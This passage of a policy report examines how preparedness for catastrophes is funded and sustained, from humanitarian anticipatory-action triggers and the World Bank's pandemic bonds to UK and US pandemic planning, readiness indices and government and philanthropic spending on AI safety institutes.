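| 2025 | 146 | Almost $120 million | $0.8 million |

The number of active plans rose from 154 in 2024 to 262 in 2025, so agencies are spreading a fairly constant amount of money over more plans. They reached 9.6 million people in 2025, far fewer than the year before, but spent more per person.

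These totals held up during severe cuts to aid. ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory action in fragile and conflict-affected settings, December 2025* (2025) gives a projection that humanitarian funding would fall by up to 45% between 2023 and the end of 2025. But agencies had used earlier money to develop many of the plans they relied on in 2025, so the full effect of the cuts may take longer to appear.

Practitioners distinguish "fuel" money, which pays for the help itself, from "build" money, which pays for forecasts, staff and planning. Build money is easier to cut because the cuts don't cause hunger immediately. The Anticipation Hub's *The impacts of humanitarian funding cuts on anticipatory action* draws on survey responses from 26 organisations in mid-2025. Several had frozen operations or cancelled agreements, and others could no longer gather and analyse data properly. One had no confirmed build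 money for 2026 onwards. The sample is too small to measure the damage, but FEWS NET also went offline for several months after the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025.

A fund cannot release money in response to a forecast that nobody produces, so each plan should name a second source of data and specify what happens if both sources are missing. Donors should also ask who pays for the fund's forecasts.

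### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a trigger that worked as written but released the money too late. The Bank launched the facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to respond to Ebola in West Africa, to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries during a large outbreak. Most of the money was to come from insurance. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, and agreed to lose part of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. Insurance companies took on similar risks through contracts called swaps. The bonds and swaps together provided up to $425 million of cover.

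According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- There had been at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that belonged to the Bank's lending arms.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total.
- Cases in those countries were growing exponentially, as judged by an independent firm.

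The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, so the 12-week condition alone ruled out any payment before 24 March 2020. The growth condition was the last to be met, according to *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*, a report by the insurance trade publication Artemis. The outbreak met it on 31 March, but the firm needed two weeks of data and did not report until mid-April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million, the maximum payout for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by the end of September, eight months after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

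The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions for payment. This count understates how late the payment came, because many of these countries could test very few people. The money could have been most useful before the virus arrived, for training staff and buying protective equipment, but the rules did not allow payments for preparedness or to countries without an outbreak.

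The same weakness had already appeared in an Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018. The outbreak killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance never paid because too few people died in a second country. The facility's smaller cash fund was more useful in this case because a committee could release money at its discretion. It paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo.

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the insurance, and the poorest countries received almost twice as much. Bondholders lost $132.5 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and the swaps covered the rest of the payout. If donors had put the premiums into an ordinary fund instead, they would have had just over half as much money but could have spent it in January.

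Disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay in paying. The Bank had begun planning a successor to the facility in 2019. It did not renew the insurance when the bonds and swaps matured on 15 July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

### Why triggers fail

The basic fault of both the pandemic insurance and the 2011 famine declaration was that people had to die before money was released. Insurers prefer triggers based on deaths because deaths are easier to verify than forecasts, and because a trigger that is rarely met costs less to insure. Earlier signs, such as rainfall, food prices or the first cluster of cases, are less certain but usually better for anyone trying to prevent the deaths. They cause more false alarms, which the agency can weigh as in the example with two triggers.

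A trigger can also fail if it relies on data from someone with a stake in the result. Governments supplied the case counts for the pandemic insurance. A government that hides an outbreak to protect trade delays its own payment, and one that wants the money has a reason to exaggerate. Satellite images and river measurements are harder to influence. AI companies have the same conflict of interest when they run the tests for their own if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a system proves to have a stated capability.

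Adding conditions to a trigger makes it less likely to release money in time and harder to plan around. If six independent conditions each had a 90% chance of being met in time, the chance of meeting all six would be 53%. Real conditions tend to be met together, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, a health minister in February 2020 could not have known whether the money would come in March, in May or never, and so could not have relied on it to hire nurses.

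Some threats do not suit a single trigger. Chatham House notes that a trigger is easier to define for a sudden event such as a flood than for a slow crisis with several causes. It also cites research that found little evidence that such funding could do much to prevent serious, long-running crises. Somalia in 2011 was a crisis of that type, whereas most of the good evidence comes from river floods. For slow crises, it is probably better to release a small sum on the first poor forecast and more as rains fail and food prices rise. A named official should also be able to release a limited amount when the situation is clearly getting worse but has not met the trigger.

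Before committing any money, an agency can test a trigger by checking when it would have released funds in past disasters. If the planned help would have arrived too late, the agency needs an earlier trigger or faster delivery.

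## Keeping an institution and its preparations alive

A trigger works only if, when the forecast arrives, the fund still has money and the people who would deliver the help still have jobs. Preparations for a pandemic may sit unused for ten years or more. In that time governments change, drugs expire and trained staff leave. Somebody has to be responsible for the risk during those years, pay for upkeep, and check whether the preparations would work.

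### Who has to answer a warning

Most warnings reach officials who have no obligation to reply. Governments have tried at least five ways of changing that:

| Arrangement | Powers | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named owner for each risk (UK) | A lead department must plan for the risk and answer to Parliament | The department's own |
| A duty to reply publicly (US transport safety) | The transport secretary must answer each recommendation from crash investigators within 90 days | About $140 million a year, mostly for the investigations |
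| A parliamentary committee (Finland) | Seventeen members of parliament review a government report on the future in each electoral term | A small staff paid by parliament |
| An independent commissioner (Wales) | The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer publicly | Roughly £1.5 million to £2 million a year |
| A statutory assessment (US) | The homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA must assess catastrophic risks every ten years | The law provides none |

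In July 2026 the UK government published a new edition of its risk list, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The guide puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. Each risk has a lead department. The department's top civil servant answers to its minister, who answers to Parliament, according to the government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*.

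This has had some effect. The UK government reports that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, has worked with them to write an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. The plans give rough thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take charge. But it can be hard to find out who owns a risk. In December 2025 a parliamentary question asked the health department to identify its chief risk officer for national security. The minister replied that each risk had a designated owner but named no one (Parallel Parliament, *Department of Health and Social Care*, 2025). The business department gave a similar answer, but added that its minister and top civil servant were ultimately responsible (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2025).

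An owner can also prepare for the wrong version of a risk. According to NHS Providers, which represents English hospital trusts, health department official Emma Reed told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that the department planned mainly for influenza before 2020. It expected any other new infectious disease to stay within health settings and kill few people.

A duty to reply makes it harder for a government department to ignore a warning, but the department can satisfy that duty for years by replying that it is still studying the matter. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash and recommends a change, the transport secretary must say in writing whether the department will make it, and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the reply. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA airliner in 1996 and killed 230 people, the board asked regulators to reduce flammable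 vapour in such tanks. The regulators did not do so until 2008.

The UK has no such legal duty for public inquiries. Its government nevertheless published answers to 19 recommendations from the COVID-19 inquiry's second report and promised to track its commitments on a public dashboard, which a future government could stop updating.

Finland's Committee for the Future dates from 1993. Its clearest effect is that every government must write a report on long-term questions, which parliament must debate. The committee has little say over laws or budgets, so ministers can endorse its conclusions without acting on them.

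A 2015 law gives the Welsh commissioner for future generations more leverage. A public body must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal. If it declines to follow them, it must publish its reasons, but the commissioner cannot veto its decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a proposed motorway costing more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited the motorway's cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition influenced the decision.

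#### The American assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets the most demanding formal requirements. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* set a December 2023 deadline for the first assessment and required it to include expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences.

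Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did the work for the government at RAND. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising for the next decade. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, writes that the report was published around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline.

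Willis and colleagues decided not to focus on probabilities because the evidence for some threats is so thin that they would have had little confidence in any figure. They also thought that comparing such different threats by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They do give figures where there is a physical record, as with supervolcanic eruptions, which have about a 0.0067% chance of occurring each year, or 0.2% over 30 years. For nuclear war, they found estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%.

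Their caution is reasonable, but Congress had asked for a total. Without one, an official has little basis for deciding whether these threats deserve $100 million a year or $10 billion. Willis and colleagues recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate and funding research where it is not, so an agency at least knows what kind of work to start.

Officials can easily ignore the rest of the Act. It requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and a national exercise to test it. The U.S. Code requires the exercise within a year of officials adding the strategy to federal plans, but it sets no deadline for adding the strategy, so the exercise may never come due. The Act also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

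The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes an earlier, stronger version, with a committee of senior officials from across government co-chaired by a representative of the president. Congress left that group out of the final law. FEMA, which shares responsibility for the assessment, has an uncertain future. President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The next assessment is not due until 2033.

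A legislature that wants to improve on this could combine the Act's assessment with the kind of reply that transport investigators receive within 90 days. A named official would then have to answer yes or no to each recommendation and give a date. This would cost very little, and anyone could check whether the official had replied.

### Pandemic preparedness from 2005 to COVID-19

Pandemic preparation shows what happens to an institution between emergencies. In late 2005, the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Congress provided $6.1 billion by mid-2006. The money paid for antiviral drugs, vaccines and new ways of making vaccines. Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA),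 which pays companies to develop medical products that have few ordinary customers.

The 2009 influenza pandemic came from a different strain, H1N1, and was much milder than planners had feared. The government could immediately send states 11 million courses of antiviral drugs. Vaccine first became available in October, about six months after scientists identified the virus, and most of it arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The government also distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, from the national stockpile and never fully replaced them.

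After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion, including about $1 billion to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks. In early 2018, with that money running out, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries. The outbreak also led to the World Bank's pandemic insurance, which paid too late in 2020. It also led governments and foundations to launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017, with $460 million to develop vaccines before an epidemic.

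CEPI was a better investment. It funded work at Oxford on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and the Oxford team used the same method to make its COVID-19 vaccine. On 23 January 2020, a week before WHO declared an international emergency, CEPI announced grants for three COVID-19 vaccines. It could act this quickly because it already had money, scientific advisers and contracts with laboratories.

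The best-known warning came in September 2019 from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts that WHO and the World Bank had set up the year before. The board said a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It asked heads of government to spend more on preparedness and treat it as part of national security.

The board had no money to distribute and no power to demand an answer. Its warning came only about three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, which was enough time for a health ministry to order masks and check its stockpile, but not to build a vaccine factory. The board was repeating what earlier panels had recommended after Ebola, so the delay began earlier, when governments neglected those recommendations.

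Once COVID-19 arrived, money was no longer the main constraint. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in 2020 and 2021, mostly to support households, businesses and local governments. The government's programme to develop and buy vaccines cost about $18 billion, nearly three times as much as the entire influenza plan of 2005–06.

Preparing for the next pandemic drew less support than responding to COVID-19. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, about 1.4% of what Congress had approved for COVID-19. The White House asked for $88.2 billion over five years in its 2023 budget, but Congress did not create the programme. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) sought $3.5 billion for its next five years and had raised about $1.5 billion by the end of its main fundraising conference in March 2022.

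The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund that November to help poorer countries improve laboratories, disease surveillance and health staffing. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international aid. In its first two rounds, over nearly three years, the fund awarded about $885 million to projects in 75 countries. This was less than a tenth of one year's estimated shortfall, though still useful to laboratories that had no money.

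### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began closing programmes in early 2025. It dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for disease surveillance abroad. In March the health department tried to withdraw about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and other recipients, though a court blocked the cuts for the states that sued. The United States left WHO in January 2026. WHO had already reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

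BARDA's withdrawal from mRNA vaccines is the clearest loss of a capacity that takes a long time to build. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make part of a virus, so a manufacturer can begin work as soon as it knows the genome. In 2020 Moderna gave a volunteer the first trial dose about nine weeks after scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. BARDA had backed Moderna's work on a Zika vaccine in 2016, and that work helped prepare for the coronavirus even though the Zika emergency had faded.

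In May 2025 the health department cancelled $766 million in awards for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few late-stage contracts finish. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against upper-airway infections and that the money would go to safer and broader vaccines.

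The mRNA vaccines' protection against severe COVID-19 lasted longer than their protection against infection, which faded within months. Speed is also the main benefit of preparing for an unknown virus, and a slower vaccine would have to be much better to make up for several extra months of deaths. It would have been prudent to fund the alternatives and keep the mRNA projects until an alternative could match their speed.

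CEPI kept part of the work going by agreeing in December 2025 to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccine. That is about 7% of what the United States had cancelled, so having several funders can save one promising project but cannot replace a large government's funding.

### Testing the cycle of panic and neglect

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described the pattern as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money pours in during an outbreak and disappears afterwards. Emergency spending by Congress fits the first half of this claim fairly well:

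| Date | What prompted it | Emergency money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–06 | H5N1 bird flu, before any pandemic | $6.1 billion |
| 2009 | H1N1 influenza pandemic | $7.7 billion |
| 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | $5.4 billion |
| 2016 | Zika | $1.1 billion |
| 2020–21 | COVID-19 | About $4.6 trillion, mostly economic relief |

The 2005–06 funding is an exception, because Congress acted on a warning. It helped that the disease was already killing people abroad and that Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the government.

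To test for neglect, it is better to look at the regular annual budgets. These are three of the main American ones, in millions of dollars and without adjusting for inflation:

| Programme | Earlier year | 2020 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDC emergency grants to health departments | 940 (2002) | 675 | 735 |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 515 (2004) | 276 | 305 |
| BARDA's research and development | 415 (2014) | 562 | 1,015 |

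The grants for health departments lost about half their value after inflation between 2002 and 2020, and those for hospitals lost about 60%. Congress had funded them after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, then let them shrink gradually through several outbreaks. BARDA's budget rose over the same period. The companies BARDA funds have an interest in lobbying for it, and it can point to new drugs and vaccines, whereas a health department can mostly show that it has kept its staff.

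The cuts of 2025 are another exception to the usual account of neglect, in which officials forget about a threat. Officials knew about H5N1, which had been spreading among American dairy cattle since early 2024. About 70 people in the United States had caught it, and one had died that January. But officials had changed their minds about vaccines, foreign aid and the role of the federal government. An advocate who assumes they forgot will respond with reminders, which do little to persuade people who disagree.

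The claim that funding runs in a cycle is therefore right about emergency money but too simple about the years between emergencies. A funder should look at each budget separately and expect staff and local services to suffer most.

### The White House health security office

Presidents of both parties have repeatedly closed the small White House office that coordinates work on epidemics, or merged it into another:

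| Year | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1998 | Clinton's National Security Council creates a health security post |
| 2001 | Bush's staff abolish it, then restore the function after the anthrax attacks |
| 2009 | Obama's staff merge the office into other parts of the council |
| 2016 | After Ebola, they create a directorate for global health security and biodefence |
| 2018 | Trump's staff merge it into a directorate that also covers weapons of mass destruction |
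| 2021 | Biden restores the separate directorate |
| 2023 | A second office opens, which Congress had required by law |
| 2025 | The second Trump administration leaves the office required by law largely unstaffed |

The official who had led the merged directorate argued in 2020 that the work had continued with less duplication. That may be true, and nobody can show that a separate office would have changed the response to COVID-19. But people who know the plans leave with each reorganisation. In 2016 the Obama administration left its successors a 69-page guide to handling a new epidemic, which they did not use in 2020.

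Congress passed the 2022 law to end this cycle by making the second office permanent. The law protected the office's legal existence, but a president can still leave its posts empty. Congress would have needed to require regular publications from the office and to hold hearings when none appeared.

### Paying for upkeep

In 2006 California spent more than $200 million on three mobile hospitals, about 50 million respirators, 2,400 ventilators and equipment for thousands of extra beds. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to store and maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. When COVID-19 arrived, the mobile hospitals were gone and the state was competing with other buyers for ventilators.

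The saving was under 3% of the purchase price. The state had already spent the $200 million by 2011, so it only had to compare the cost of upkeep with the harm the stockpile might avert. If the chance of a severe pandemic was 3% a year, the upkeep was worth paying for if the stockpile would avert more than about $190 million of harm in one ($5.8 million ÷ 0.03). California's real bill would have been higher because it would have had to replace expired respirators, but it could have given up the respirators and kept the ventilators.

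The Green Climate Fund, an international fund for developing countries, has committed nearly $2 billion to climate information and warning systems in more than 100 countries. Fakhruddin and Ward (2026), in *Financing Early Warning Systems That Deliver and Endure*, report that its grants are suited to buying equipment but not to running it. Many national weather services have no stable budget for staff and repairs, and plans to transfer the running costs to them often fail. Both authors work for the fund, Ward as an evaluator, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

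One proposal is to sell specialised forecasts to airlines, farms and energy companies to help pay for the warning system. That may work for weather, but there is no similar market for daily pandemic forecasts. A government can instead choose preparations that have an everyday use. In 2022 Britain signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna, which has since built a vaccine factory at Harwell in Oxfordshire. The factory makes vaccines for ordinary respiratory diseases and can switch to a new virus in an emergency. Routine production keeps its staff in practice, and a minister who closed it would lose a source of vaccines that people use every winter.

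A separate source of income helps sustain preparations that have no everyday use. Finland pays for its emergency stockpiles with a small levy on energy, which goes into a fund outside the main budget. In March 2020 it opened its store of medical equipment while many other countries were running out of masks. But protected funding did not guarantee good management. A few weeks later, the agency in charge agreed to spend about €10 million on masks from unproven suppliers. The first masks turned out to be unfit for hospitals, and the agency's director resigned.

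### Exercises, and what people do with the results

From 18 to 20 October 2016, Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's plans for a severe influenza pandemic. More than 950 people from central government, the health services and eight local emergency partnerships took part, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017). In the scenario, up to half the population fell ill and hundreds of thousands of people were at risk of dying.

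The *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) lists areas where services could not bring in enough extra staff and equipment. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care homes could look after them. The MJ, a magazine for local government, quotes the overall finding that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

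The official report already showed the weakness in the follow-up. Public Health England, which wrote it, noted that the lessons were not necessarily its corporate position and suggested that "appropriate organisations" review them and decide whether to do anything more. The COVID-19 inquiry later heard that the government had kept the lessons from local authorities, who would have had to carry out many of them.

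The UK government's *Annex A* states that ministers accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". However, evidence to the inquiry indicated that officials had completed only eight of the 22 before the pandemic. Reed testified that important parts of the programme set up after Cygnus had not been a priority. One reason was that the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

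After Exercise Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation that ministers used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. But the exercise also strengthened a narrow view of the threat. Because it began with influenza already widespread, participants did not have to consider how to stop a new virus from spreading. Reed was not aware of any earlier discussion of mass quarantine or closing borders. Exercise Alice, also held in 2016, had involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine, but it received much less attention.

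The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) devotes a section to "a lack of action" after exercises, and concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness, according to REHIS, a Scottish environmental health institute. The UK government has since accepted that it was less prepared than it should have been, and in autumn 2025 it ran a large exercise called Pegasus.

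An outsider can judge an exercise by what changed in the following year. After the finding about care homes, the health department could have made an official responsible for the problem, set a deadline and chosen a test, such as phoning 50 homes to ask how many hospital patients they could take within a week. Repeating the calls a year later would have shown whether anything had improved. Without this kind of follow-up, an exercise mostly teaches participants how the plan will fail.

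### Counting stock and staff

Even an accurate inventory can give a false picture of readiness. In early 2020 the US national stockpile had thousands of ventilators, but more than 2,000 were unavailable because the maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. Britain had a large store of protective equipment for influenza but no gowns, although its scientific advisers had recommended in June 2019 that it buy them.

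A useful audit tests a random sample of the stockpile by opening boxes, switching on machines and timing deliveries. It should also check whether the product does what its buyers expected. Britain spent £424 million on the antiviral drug Tamiflu and wrote off £74 million of it because hospitals and clinics had not recorded how they stored it. In 2014 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and that there was no good evidence it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers thought it saved lives among patients already in hospital. Governments had bought large quantities before independent reviewers could see the full trial data.

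Staff are harder to count than supplies because a vacancy is less visible than an empty shelf. US state and local health departments lost at least 38,000 jobs between the 2008 recession and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. An audit can count the trained people who could start work the next day and check whether the same nurse is listed in more than one hospital's emergency plan.

### Readiness scores and COVID-19

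The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, two months before the first known COVID-19 cases. The index scores 195 countries' readiness for epidemics out of 100, using 140 questions in six categories, as *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* explains. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of the pandemic.

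An early comparison, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores on the index and their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so countries with better scores had slightly more reported deaths, if anything. The correlation for the Joint External Evaluation, WHO's own readiness assessment, was 0.37. Most published comparisons found similar results, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

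The relationship between index scores and deaths depends partly on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). This relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). The virus reached some well-connected rich countries early, and vaccines later helped countries that could buy and deliver them.

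Reported deaths are also a poor basis for comparing countries. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. Suppose one country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and reports 75 of them, while another has 200 and reports 18. The first country's reported death rate would be about four times the second's, even though its true rate was half as high.

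Ledesma and colleagues corrected for missing deaths, age and national income. After these corrections, a 10% higher score, such as 55 instead of 50, was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days and 10% fewer in the first 300, though the second result was borderline. This is the best defence of the index, but it has weaknesses. The corrected death totals come from a statistical model rather than direct counts. The main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared after the pandemic had begun, with the 2019 edition as a check. One of the researchers works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and another had helped lead the index.

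In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured excess deaths instead of using reported COVID-19 deaths. For 59 countries with complete monthly records, they calculated how many more people died of any cause than earlier trends predicted. Countries with higher scores on the 2021 index tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they compared advanced economies only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years.

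Jang and colleagues concluded that the index mainly reflects a country's general strength, including its wealth and institutions. A minister therefore cannot assume that raising the score will save lives, though the index still has some value. Their sample leaves out most poor countries, where a basic laboratory might make more difference. Early detection and the risk environment, which includes political stability and infrastructure, were more informative than the other four categories.

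Trust may explain some of what the scores miss. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other, whereas readiness scores explained little. As defenders of the index point out, it had already given the United States very poor marks for access to healthcare and public confidence in government. But good laboratories and plans raised the overall score enough to hide those failings, and most people saw only the ranking.

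A funder should therefore use readiness scores to find specific gaps and look elsewhere for evidence of performance, such as responses to the small outbreaks that happen every year. Under a target called 7-1-7, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete the first response within another seven. When officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda checked 41 past events against these deadlines, only 11 had met all three. For each of the other 30, the officials could see which step was late and what had delayed it.

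## Who has paid for work on AI risk, how much and when

Preparations for harm from advanced AI have no track record like the one small outbreaks provide for the 7-1-7 target, but it is possible to check who has paid for them and when. Most of the money goes to testing what new AI systems can do, researching how to keep them under control, and defending against people who misuse them. Researchers had warned about these risks for years before the first government AI safety institutes opened in 2023.

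### United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI systems for the US government. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 deal, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

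Most of the larger figures in the news are not money that CAISI can spend. Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the programme may do and how much Congress may later give it, and an appropriation provides the money. These were the main figures for CAISI in early December 2026:

| Amount per year | What it is | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | In force, and roughly continued by a stopgap law |
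| $20 million | Authorisation for 2027 to 2032 | Approved by a House committee |
| $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 | Awaiting a decision by Congress |
| About $100 million | What the sponsor of the House bill thinks CAISI needs | Proposed as an amendment, then withdrawn |

The House science committee unanimously approved the $20 million authorisation on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. An article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, reports an authorisation of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, probably because it describes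 a broader AI bill that Obernolte has also been negotiating.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the $28 million request and puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $11 million, slightly above Congress's figure. The same request would give CAISI $17 million more but cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about $115 million, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Congress has not yet decided whether to give CAISI its increase for 2027. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the government is running on a stopgap law, largely at 2026 levels, until 11 December. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) describes talks deadlocked over the defence budget and the war in Iran. CAISI has almost nothing to do with this dispute. The Senate Appropriations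 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for the bill that funds NIST, and the $28 million for CAISI is about 0.03% of that. But CAISI cannot get its increase until the dispute is settled, and some Democrats want to postpone a settlement until they take control of Congress in January.

If an experienced tester costs $400,000 a year including equipment and overheads (a figure invented for illustration), $10 million pays for 25 testers, $28 million for 70 and $100 million for 250. Obernolte could not say which of these teams CAISI needs. A list of the systems it should test each year, and how thoroughly, would make that much easier to answer.

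### United Kingdom

Britain started earlier and with more money. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government promised to keep the taskforce's annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030, provided the need remained. Ministers also had an industrial motive, since they wanted Britain to have AI capabilities of its own. In February 2025 they renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

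The chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute a further £120 million (about $160 million) in the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this money covers. If it covers three years, like the new money for a separate institute on the economics of AI, it comes to £40 million a year, still about five times CAISI's entire budget.

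The Budget also included £165 million for protection against biological threats. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them, and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Professional Security (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) go beyond what their operators allowed.

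The size of the British package depends on what counts as AI risk:

| What to include | Items | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks from AI systems themselves | AI Security Institute (£120 million), agent unit (£40 million) | £160 million |
| Biological threats | AI laboratory (£100 million), surveillance and countermeasures (£65 million) | £325 million |
| Computer security | Centre for finding weaknesses (£70 million), national "cyber shield" (£60 million) | £455 million |

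techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the security items at more than £415 million, because it lists everything in the table except the agent unit. It also gives a total of more than £700 million, which includes investment in British AI companies and help for local authorities to adopt AI. Someone comparing Britain with the United States should use the £160 million, because CAISI's budget does not pay for medical countermeasures or start-ups. techUK represents technology companies and had lobbied for the institute's increase, so its praise for the package is not independent.

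### Foundations and wealthy donors

Private donors paid for most of the early work. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety the same year, according to Observer's survey of technology philanthropists. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

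Coefficient is the largest private funder in the field, but by its own account it spent too slowly in 2024. It had taken the warning seriously for nine years, had billions of dollars behind it and did not need to win votes, so the obstacles that hold back governments cannot explain the delay. In February 2025 it offered $40 million for technical research. In 2026 it committed up to $160 million, its largest grant for technical AI safety so far, to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests.

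Several other funders have also grown quickly. Their published figures measure different things:

| Funder | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
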